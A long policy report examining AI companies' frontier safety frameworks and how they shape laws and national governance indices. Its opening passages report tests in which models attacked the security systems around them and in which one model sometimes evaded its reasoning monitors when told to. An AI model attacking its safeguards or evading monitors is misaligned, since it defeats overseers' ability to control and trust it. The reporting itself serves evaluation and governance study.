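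OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

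OpenAI then had to show that it could guard against both misuse of Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test tempted the models to attack the security systems around them instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

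The framework clearly had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and, according to Constantin, accepted monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs. But OpenAI itself judged that a 91.5% refusal rate was sufficient, and *Path to Astra* does not give a rate that would have been too low. ailabwatch had pointed to this gap in 2025, arguing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

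The evidence might have led a more cautious assessor to wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes, when told to, evade the monitors that were one of the safeguards against harmful actions. OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. The US government had no formal part in the decision. A White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

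### What the frameworks assume

The frameworks assume that the risks most in need of planning are catastrophic and come mainly from misuse and loss of control. Anthropic limits its policy to the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, existential threats among them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is somewhat broader because it also covers rapid shifts in the global balance of power, which could happen without anyone misusing a model or losing control of one.

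Most harms to rights, work and the environment therefore fall outside the frameworks. Discrimination by hiring software is not novel, and job losses may build up over years, so both would probably fail OpenAI's criteria. Anthropic calls catastrophic risks "not the only risks we consider important" and addresses others through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. But a government that took its idea of AI risk from these frameworks would overlook many harms. Of the five dimensions in the Global Index on Responsible AI, only trust and safety overlaps much with the frameworks.

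Companies can move this boundary, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Its first framework covered persuasion, with a Critical level for models that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped the category on the grounds that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that the need for a wider response from society does not excuse OpenAI from acting too. A few months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. That two leading companies treated the same risk differently suggests that the boundary depends on the company's judgment as well as on the danger.

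The frameworks also mostly treat the individual model as the thing to govern. OpenAI's definition of the Critical cybersecurity level, for example, describes what "a model" can do. This approach suits a risk such as weapons design, where the danger comes largely from the model's knowledge, but it suits other risks less well. When a police force uses an ordinary face-recognition system unlawfully, the problem is the force's conduct, which no capability threshold would detect.

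Anthropic has partly moved away from this assumption. The relevant column of its policy is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and whether AI systems meet the sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on them and what they can access. The same model could therefore be below the threshold in a small business and above it inside a leading AI company. OpenAI has also started to look beyond the finished model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation for individual training runs.

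Developers also assume that they can judge their own tests. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company provides for outside review by people with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. The trust approves the reviewers, who can publish their disagreements. But the policy requires such a review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated AI research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The trust can also request a review at any time. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

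Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, rather than developers themselves, eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. A public standard that copied the current self-assessment process would therefore fall short of what Anthropic recommends.

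Finally, the frameworks assume that development continues unless something stops it. A company carries on until a threshold is reached. Amodei states the underlying view explicitly, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

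This assumption weakened during 2026. OpenAI's proposal for training runs would have the company produce safety documentation before it continues a run, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has also held back models for reasons outside its four thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the company kept its Mythos model from general release that April because of the model's ability to find security flaws. None of Anthropic's thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. The company acted well, but a government that had copied its thresholds would have had no rule that covered the case.

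### The retreat from commitments to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original framework firmly committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the second list.

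Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Some conditional commitments to delay remain. Suppose that Anthropic builds a model that crosses the automated AI research threshold:

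| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak safeguards has such a model, now or soon | No commitment to delay |

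Anthropic wrote the new policy with the last of these situations in mind, which is where a public promise to pause would matter most. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). This doesn't commit the company to pausing, so outsiders can't hold it to anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

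The argument about competitors is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because it depends on Anthropic's estimate of what its rivals are about to do. Anthropic's later conduct also complicates it. In November 2026 the company announced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to help improve future AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). A company can evidently slow down alone for a while, but a six-week delay gives up much less ground to rivals than an open-ended pause would, so this doesn't refute the company's reasoning.

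OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier. It once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", a limit that Fortune (2025) contrasts with the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for minimising them. The newer rules let OpenAI release a model with Critical capabilities if it judges the safeguards sufficient, as it did with Astra.

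In 2026, a review panel for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk.

The frameworks also change quickly. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions and twice revised its definition of the automated research threshold. The Oxford Insights index and the AGILE Index have each published about once a year. If either had copied that definition into an indicator in March, it would have been out of date before the next edition.

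### From company policy to public rule

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Each lets the developer decide some things and has the government decide others. The table below draws mainly on CSIS, which compared nine bills, codes and proposals.

| Rule | Status | What the government or code sets | What the company sets |
|---|---|---|---|
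| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | Voluntary pledge | General promises, including to assess and reduce severe risks | Its framework, its safeguards, and which risks are unacceptable |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | Which models are covered, a broad set of risks, deadlines for reporting incidents, outside evaluation with exceptions | Its framework, its levels of acceptable risk, and most safeguards |
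| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Law | Which developers are covered, what counts as catastrophic, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Its framework, capability thresholds and safeguards |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Law | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reporting and no whistleblower protection | Its framework, capability thresholds and safeguards |
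| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Law | Much the same as SB 53, plus mandatory outside evaluation | Its framework, capability thresholds and safeguards |

In all five, the company decides how dangerous a model's abilities must be before it has to act. Where governments set numbers, they use them for other purposes, such as defining which developers the law covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. It treats a risk as catastrophic at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but neither this threshold nor the coverage rule defines when a model is too dangerous to release.

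The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. CSIS thinks the text probably reflects negotiation with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. CSIS sees Anthropic's handling of Mythos as consistent with the promise, but points out that no authority could have forced the decision and that another company might have released the model.

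The EU goes furthest in setting the requirements itself. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Code of Practice fills in the details. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the Californian threshold and about fifteen more above only the European one. The real numbers are probably higher, since the data include only models whose training compute Epoch can estimate.

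The EU code goes beyond the companies' own priorities by also covering large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. It is less firm on self-assessment. It requires outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry argued that even this requirement for outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act.

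California leaves more to the companies. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that SB 53 relies on developers to design and carry out suitable risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. Developers must disclose the evidence so that government bodies can check their claims. Ziosi defends this approach as a way to learn about risks before writing stricter rules. That is a reasonable case for a first law, but the approach lets a state have a binding AI safety law without a safety standard of its own.

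An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have stopped developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, and the first version required third-party evaluations. Neither provision was in the bill the governor signed. Legislators also removed the first version's whistleblower protections. In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it, and none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes a shutdown requirement. CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

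Illinois kept the outside evaluations that California and New York had dropped. Under SB 315, evaluators must report when a developer has not complied, and they can face penalties if they neglect their duties. Outside evaluation addresses the problem of companies judging their own tests. It does less about companies setting their own standards, because checking whether a company followed its own framework does not show whether the framework was strict enough.

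The same difficulty arises when a company revises its framework. CSIS describes SB 53 and RAISE as narrow disclosure requirements, so a company could probably drop a commitment to pause without breaking either law if it published the change and followed the new version. The company would have lowered the standard in practice, but an index that scores only the text of the law would record no change.

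Companies now also write documents specifically for these laws. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. It still describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Readers therefore have to consult the compliance document to learn what a company is legally bound to do, since its better-known framework may promise more or less than that.

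### Did companies write the rules?

CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which governments and companies developed the rules together between 2023 and 2025. It rejects the idea that the EU exported its rules to the United States, and its account doesn't fit the idea that companies simply wrote the laws either. Many of the same people took part in several places. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before he worked on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the California report that preceded SB 53. A handful of companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave input almost everywhere, as did many of the same civil society groups, some of which shared philanthropic funders. People from the Global South were largely absent.

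The overlap has continued since the laws passed. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are not surprising, because expertise in this field is scarce. They make it harder to tell which ideas came from government and which from industry, but they don't show that the report favours anyone.

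The origin of some provisions is clearer. The 10²⁶ figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and most of the state bills adopted it. The EU's attention to fundamental rights goes beyond anything in the companies' thresholds. The central idea, that developers write safety frameworks with capability thresholds, owes more to industry. CSIS calls the executive order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, but Anthropic had published its framework the month before. A law can therefore take its definition of who must comply from government and its idea of what compliance involves from the companies.

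CSIS's method may overstate the agreement between governments and industry. To represent industry, it used a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators while they were debating the state bills, rather than a framework that a company uses internally. Since the proposal was written to influence the bills, some similarity is to be expected. But CSIS also cites a 2025 Oxford study that found close alignment between several companies' actual frameworks and the EU code, so its conclusion doesn't rest on the Anthropic proposal alone.

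In the US Congress, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would apply the state laws' core requirements nationally and block states from making their own laws on AI development for three years. In November, Amodei proposed that federal legislation also include embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

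## By what routes do developers' frameworks reach a country's score?

A developer's framework can reach a country's score by four routes:

1. Index makers use company documents as evidence about a country. For example, they might count a model card, in which a company describes a model's abilities and test results, as a sign that the country tests its AI.
2. They give credit for laws that rely on developers' frameworks, such as California's SB 53.
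3. They take their list of risks, or their vocabulary, from developers.
4. They give the top mark to whatever the leaders currently do. If the leaders' rules rely on developers' frameworks, so does the top mark.

No published index appears to score countries mainly by developers' frameworks. The indices that use company documents draw only a small part of their evidence from them. Developers' frameworks probably affect scores more through the credit countries get for their laws, but this effect is harder to measure because most indices don't record who first set a law's standards.

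The best case to study is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries published in Beijing in November. It uses company documents in several places, and its appendix gives every scoring rule, so anyone can work out how the scores would change without those documents.

### Company documents as evidence

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the AI policies of seven countries and the EU using only laws, strategies, government guidance and other official documents, rather than company documents. It ties each score to the provision that supports it, and records where the researchers searched and what evidence was missing. Official documents are enough because the scores cover only what the policies provide on paper, not whether anyone enforces them.

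Company documents are harder to avoid in an index that also covers what happens in practice. Governments leave some evidence of this. Adams and colleagues recorded whether a policy has a responsible body, a plan, a budget and monitoring. They also looked for evidence of implementation and found it in 55% of the cases where a framework was active (45% in the Global South). But this evidence mostly covers what governments have done. To learn whether developers test their models before release, an index maker has to look at the developers, who hold most of the records.

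The AGILE Index contains some company data, but nothing from a safety framework. Zeng and colleagues measure businesses' willingness to adopt AI with a 2022 survey by IBM, which sells AI. They score a country's participation in international governance using only its membership of a standards committee and the declarations and bodies that governments join.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from the same Beijing group, makes more use of companies. Yi Zeng, the AGILE Index's chief scientist, introduced it in February 2025. It scores 40 countries on six pillars and ranks the United States first (76.0), followed by the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7). Companies affect the scores in two places.

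One route is international participation, where the index counts how many of ten activities a country has taken part in, including the companies' Seoul pledge. Six countries get credit for the pledge: the United States, Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The pledge makes little difference to the United States, which took part in all ten activities. The Emirates took part in only three, so without the pledge they would have two, the same as Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

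The other is the pillar on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Government strategy is supposed to supply 60% of this pillar, but the methodology lists it as "Currently None". The remaining 40% comes from grades the Future of Life Institute gave six companies in 2024. A country can therefore score on this pillar only through companies based there, and only three countries have a graded company. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D−, while Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI failed.

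These grades probably had a small effect on the ranking. Suppose the index averages its six pillars equally, as the AGILE Index does with its four, and a D earns a quarter of the available marks. Google DeepMind's grade would then add 100 × ¼ × 0.4 × ⅙, or about 1.7 points, to the United Kingdom's total. Without it, the country's lead over China would shrink from 1.9 points to about 0.2, but the top three would stay in the same order.

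The grades make countries' scores depend on companies, but an outside body set the standard, not the companies themselves. A country would gain more from this pillar if its companies met that standard. The companies did badly on it, and they still do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

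Scoring countries by their companies also requires a rule for deciding which country a multinational belongs to, and the published methodology doesn't contain one. The index counts Google DeepMind as British for the existential safety grades but gives the United Kingdom no credit for the Seoul pledge, perhaps because it treats Google's signature as American.

### Credit for laws that rely on company frameworks

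Laws supply much more of the evidence in governance indices than company documents do. The World Internet Conference lists national legal databases as a source for 25 of its 130 yes-or-no questions, and company documents or pledges for eight. Most of the laws in those databases, such as rules on labelling synthetic images or registering algorithms, do not draw on frontier safety frameworks. But a law that lets developers set the safety standard can earn the same credit as one in which the government sets it.

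The World Internet Conference, unlike the AGILE Index, counts state laws, so one such law, SB 53, could count towards several indicators. A binding state law on AI is enough for Tier B, the third of five tiers, on "Laws, policies, and ethical rules". The country rises to Tier A if a regulator has also investigated or penalised an AI product. SB 53's duties could also count under disclosure, incident reporting and developers' obligations, because the rules forbid using the same fact twice only within a single indicator.

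None of the 130 questions covers who decides how dangerous a model may be. Suppose one country's law sets a limit on what a model may be able to do, and another's requires each developer to choose and publish its own limit. Both laws impose obligations on developers, so both countries get a yes. The second country's score then rests partly on standards its developers wrote, even though the only evidence is an official statute.

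EU law creates a similar problem. The World Internet Conference credits France, Germany and Italy with EU rules that apply directly in member states. The AI Act is a government standard, but its Code of Practice lets companies set their own levels of acceptable risk. Prabhakar and colleagues include the code in the EU's policy portfolio even though they do not use company documents. They record legal force separately from content, so readers can at least see that the code is voluntary.

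Excluding company documents is therefore not enough to make an index independent of developers. The index maker would also have to trace each credited provision back to whoever first set its standard, which takes far more work than checking a list of sources.

### Risk categories and vocabulary

An index could also rely on developers to define what counts as a risk. One way to check is to compare its risk categories with theirs, such as OpenAI's three (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improving AI).

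The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses a much broader list, sorting research on AI safety into 13 topics, including privacy, bias, reliability, malicious use, alignment, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and control of AI agents. OpenAI's three areas don't include privacy or bias. The index's search keywords came from the International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts, and from DeepSeek-R1, a language model. Its figures on AI incidents come from an OECD database. Some topics, such as jailbreaks, overlap with developers' concerns, but the categories as a whole did not come from their frameworks.

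The use of DeepSeek-R1 is a separate concern because keywords from a developer's product helped determine which papers counted as safety research. China produced 28.8% of those papers and the United States 28.1%, a gap small enough that different keywords might reverse it. Repeating the search with keywords from another company's model would show whether the choice of model affected the result.

The World Internet Conference directly cites frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its references on how to classify risk, alongside UNESCO's recommendation, the EU AI Act, American and Chinese government frameworks, and academic work. Its own list of risks has five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, failures in critical systems, gradual social effects such as lost jobs, and catastrophic risks. Developers' frameworks mostly cover parts of the first and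 last.

Developers' vocabulary is most noticeable in the report's advice on severe risks, where the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, "with capability thresholds set in advance". But none of the 130 questions mentions a capability threshold, so adopting one does not raise a country's score. The questions do mention red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. That is weak evidence of borrowing from AI developers, because armed forces and cybersecurity firms used the term long before them.

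Zeng and colleagues cite an article of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI for each governance dimension, which makes the origin of their criteria easier to check. Readers still have to judge whether each indicator follows from the cited text. For the indicator on impact assessment, they cite Article 50, which recommends that countries introduce such assessments. Other links are looser. For example, they justify the dimension containing the IBM survey with a passage about public scrutiny and trust that doesn't cover how eager businesses should be to adopt AI.

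Developers' priorities may also influence governments before any index scores those governments. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about harm to people. In the foreword, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme writes that the builders of frontier systems still shape much of the global conversation, while most governments deal with AI as adopters. Both observations fit the idea that governments took their view of safety from developers, but they don't establish it, since governments could also favour technical rules because these are easier to write or less controversial.

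### A top mark set by current practice

An index maker can define the top score in advance or set it at whatever the leaders have achieved. *AI Regulation Map* (riadeane, 2026) does the latter. It scores 196 countries on five dimensions, each on a scale that runs up to 5, with 5 marking the global frontier at the time of scoring, as set by the two or three leading jurisdictions. The EU, for example, has a 5 for regulation because of the AI Act.

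The maturity index averages three of the dimensions (regulation, the range of policy tools and enforcement), and each dimension is the average of four sub-indicators. If the leaders move ahead and a country loses one point on one sub-indicator, its score for that dimension falls by 0.25 and its maturity index by about 0.08, even if the country has changed nothing. riadeane warns readers that a falling score with no change in the law most likely means the frontier has advanced.

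The top mark could also become easier to reach if the leading jurisdictions weakened their rules, because other countries could then move closer to a 5 without doing anything. Prabhakar and colleagues describe one change to such rules, the EU's 2026 revision of the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems. An index tied to developers' current practice would have the same problem, since its top standard would have fallen when Anthropic and others dropped their commitments to pause.

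The map's frontier is made up of governments, so developers can affect the top mark only through the laws those governments pass. For now, the AI Act limits that influence because it covers much more than developers' frameworks do. Developers' influence would grow if places with laws like SB 53 joined the leading jurisdictions.

Developers may have more influence through the scoring tool. Anthropic's model Claude researches and scores the countries, and riadeane, a software engineer who says they have no policy background, designed most of the method with Claude's help. Where the OECD has records on a country, Claude scores against those instead of relying on search and memory. Nobody has audited the scores, so they may or may not favour Anthropic's view of regulation. Checking is unusually easy because the map's code, research prompt, scores and monthly snapshots are all public, so anyone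 could score the same countries with another company's model.

One planned change could give developers a more direct influence on a country's score. The map already has a dimension for who shapes policy, running from closed government circles to broad participation by industry, academia and civil society. It doesn't currently affect the maturity index, but riadeane plans to include it in a new measure of democratic accountability that would count towards the index. A country might then gain marks for consulting the companies it regulates. Consultation is often sensible, but the measure would need to distinguish consulting many groups from consulting mainly developers.

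### A worked case: 24 countries and 130 questions

The World Internet Conference covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. It divides readiness for frontier AI risks into six dimensions, which are split into 22 secondary indicators and then 130 tertiary ones. Each tertiary indicator is a yes-or-no question about a fact that researchers can check.

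The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each secondary indicator: S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. There are no weights or points. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. On disclosure, for example, Tier A requires three things:

- a law that requires disclosure or labelling;
- a transparency report or safety commitment from at least one domestic actor;
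- official guidance on disclosure, or action by a regulator to supervise it.

The report treats Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and gives the share of countries that reach them. It expressly avoids ranking countries, and it doesn't combine each country's tiers into a total. A reader could make a ranking by counting the tiers charted for each country, but that would treat 22 very different indicators as equally important.

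The method has several good safeguards, including public rules for every tier. Researchers used news stories and research reports only as leads, and based their answers on primary sources such as laws and official announcements. For questions about implementation, they required a record of action, such as an enforcement decision or an emergency exercise, because passing a rule doesn't show that anyone has carried it out. They also say that a "No" means only that they found no evidence in the listed sources.

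Primary sources are less of a safeguard when a company wrote them. A model card is a primary source only for what the developer says it did. A researcher can confirm that the card exists without learning whether the tests it describes were any good.

More than a dozen companies are also listed among the report's experts and contributors, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which all develop AI models. The list doesn't distinguish people who supplied content from those who only commented. The separate writing group has members from universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference, but none from companies. The report also cites documents by Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as examples of industry practice. None of this shows that companies influenced the scoring rules, but published minutes or comments would help to settle the question.

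### Scoring without the company documents

Eight of the 130 questions, or about 6%, list company documents or pledges among their sources. They fall under five of the 22 secondary indicators. The table shows which tiers a country can still reach if the answer to all eight is "No".

| Secondary indicator | Questions answered "No" | Highest tier left | What a country still needs for Tier A |
|---|---|---|---|
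| 2.2 Evaluation benchmarks and datasets | 2.2.6: foreign institutions use a domestic benchmark or dataset | A | A maintained benchmark or dataset, plus joint international evaluations or an official testing platform |
| 2.3 Red teaming and system evaluation | 2.3.1: red-team results for specific models | A | Arrangements for assessment before release, published system-level results and official guidance |
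| 2.4 Control of deployment | 2.4.3: descriptions of access controls; 2.4.6: records of testing or safeguards before release | A | Approval or filing requirements, arrangements to suspend or withdraw systems, and a case in which a regulator has acted |
| 3.1 Disclosure and safety commitments | 3.1.2: transparency reports; 3.1.3: safety commitments; 3.1.4: progress on commitments | B | Tier A is out of reach |
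| 5.3 AI agents | 5.3.5: agent logs or descriptions of how to trace an agent's actions | A | Official rules for agents, limits on their permissions or human oversight of them, and regulatory action |

All five indicators lose Tier S, but only disclosure also loses Tier A. The other 17 secondary indicators don't change, because their conditions don't include any of the eight questions.

In the published results, more than 40% of the 24 countries (at least ten) have relatively stable arrangements for disclosure. Without the company documents, none would. Some would drop to Tier B and others to Tier C, because a country with a disclosure law and an active regulator but no official guidance doesn't qualify for B, so under these rules a report from one company helps such a country more than enforcing the law does.

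This could also change which dimension looks weakest. The report finds accountability and ecosystem governance the weakest overall. Judging from the shares given for each indicator, roughly 27% of that dimension's assessments are in Tier S or A, compared with about 36% for verification and compliance, which includes disclosure. If every country fell below Tier A on disclosure, the 36% would drop to about 22%, and a reader might conclude that checking companies' claims was a more urgent problem than assigning responsibility for AI.

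For the other four indicators, the highest available tier doesn't show how many countries would fall, because a country may currently qualify for Tier A through company documents and lack the alternatives in the table. On deployment control, for instance, a country that requires safeguards but not approval would fall from Tier A to Tier B without a company's testing records. Outsiders can't count such cases because the report gives each country's tiers but not its answers to all 130 questions. AI agents is the only indicator for which it is clear that no country would fall below Tier A.

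Red teaming is the area in which companies alone can raise a country's score the most. Published red-team results for one model are enough for Tier B. The country reaches Tier A if someone there has also published system-level test results. The listed sources for those results include research papers as well as reports from public institutes, so one company could supply both sets of results. A country could therefore reach "relatively stable arrangements" for safety testing even if its government had done nothing. That country would fall to Tier D if researchers disregarded the company's work.

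A public body can supply the same evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, so Britain could satisfy the red-teaming question without company documents. Answering "No" to all eight questions is therefore a stricter test than removing only company documents, because a country could still use public evidence to keep Tier S on red teaming if it met the other conditions.

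Several of the questions refer to "domestic actors", a term broad enough to include a bank that publishes a report on its use of AI or a university that releases a model, so a country without a frontier developer can still get credit. The eight questions therefore measure reliance on companies and other domestic organisations in general, and reliance on frontier safety frameworks in particular must be smaller.

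On the other hand, a company could satisfy some questions outside the eight, because a benchmark on GitHub, a research paper or a safety certificate might come from a developer. The 6% figure is a count of listed sources, so it could overestimate or underestimate developers' influence.

The questions also mostly measure whether companies publish, rather than whether they meet their own safety standards. OpenAI's tests of Astra would satisfy the red-teaming question for the United States even if Astra had failed them. A company's standards have more influence on the question about safety commitments, since the company decides what to promise. But that question covers only whether a commitment exists, so the United States would still get a yes even though Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February.

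Developers influence the benchmark question in a different way. A country reaches Tier S, the top tier, on evaluation benchmarks only if foreign institutions have used one of its benchmarks or datasets, and the listed evidence is foreign model and system cards. A government could fund an excellent test and still miss Tier S because no major developer abroad chose to report results on it.

The result of the removal test also depends on how the company questions are removed. Answering "No" to them keeps the Tier A rule for disclosure but makes it impossible to satisfy. If the company condition is instead deleted from the rule, Tier A requires only a disclosure law and either guidance or supervision. No country now in Tier S or A would then fall below Tier A, because they all meet those two conditions already, and some countries in lower tiers might rise. Similarly, in an index built from weighted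 averages, a tester can either score the removed items as zero or spread their weight over the rest.

There is a good argument for keeping the company condition for disclosure. A disclosure law accomplishes little if nobody discloses anything, and the only way to find out is to look at what companies publish. But the rule counts an empty report the same as a thorough one. It would be stronger if it required a regulator or independent reviewer to have checked at least one of those reports.

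## Does reliance on developers' frameworks distort the result?

Nobody appears to have scored the same countries twice, once on standards taken from developers' frameworks and once on standards from elsewhere. Apart from recalculations like the one for the World Internet Conference, in which no country stays in the top tier on disclosure when company documents are excluded, there is little direct evidence on countries. The best evidence comes from ratings of AI companies, because researchers have scored many of the same companies on standards with different origins. Standards that favour developers could raise all their scores, or could move some developers ahead of others. The evidence that they raise all scores is much stronger.

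### Twelve frameworks on two yardsticks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed rating of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 companies that had published a framework against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions.

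Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it partly addresses it, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed the results, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

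Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so most companies could triple or nearly triple their scores this way.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the same 12 frameworks for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report lists nine elements that most of them share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. It records which framework contains which element, so anyone could score the companies by counting elements, though METR doesn't grade them itself.

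| Company | Elements on METR's list (of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

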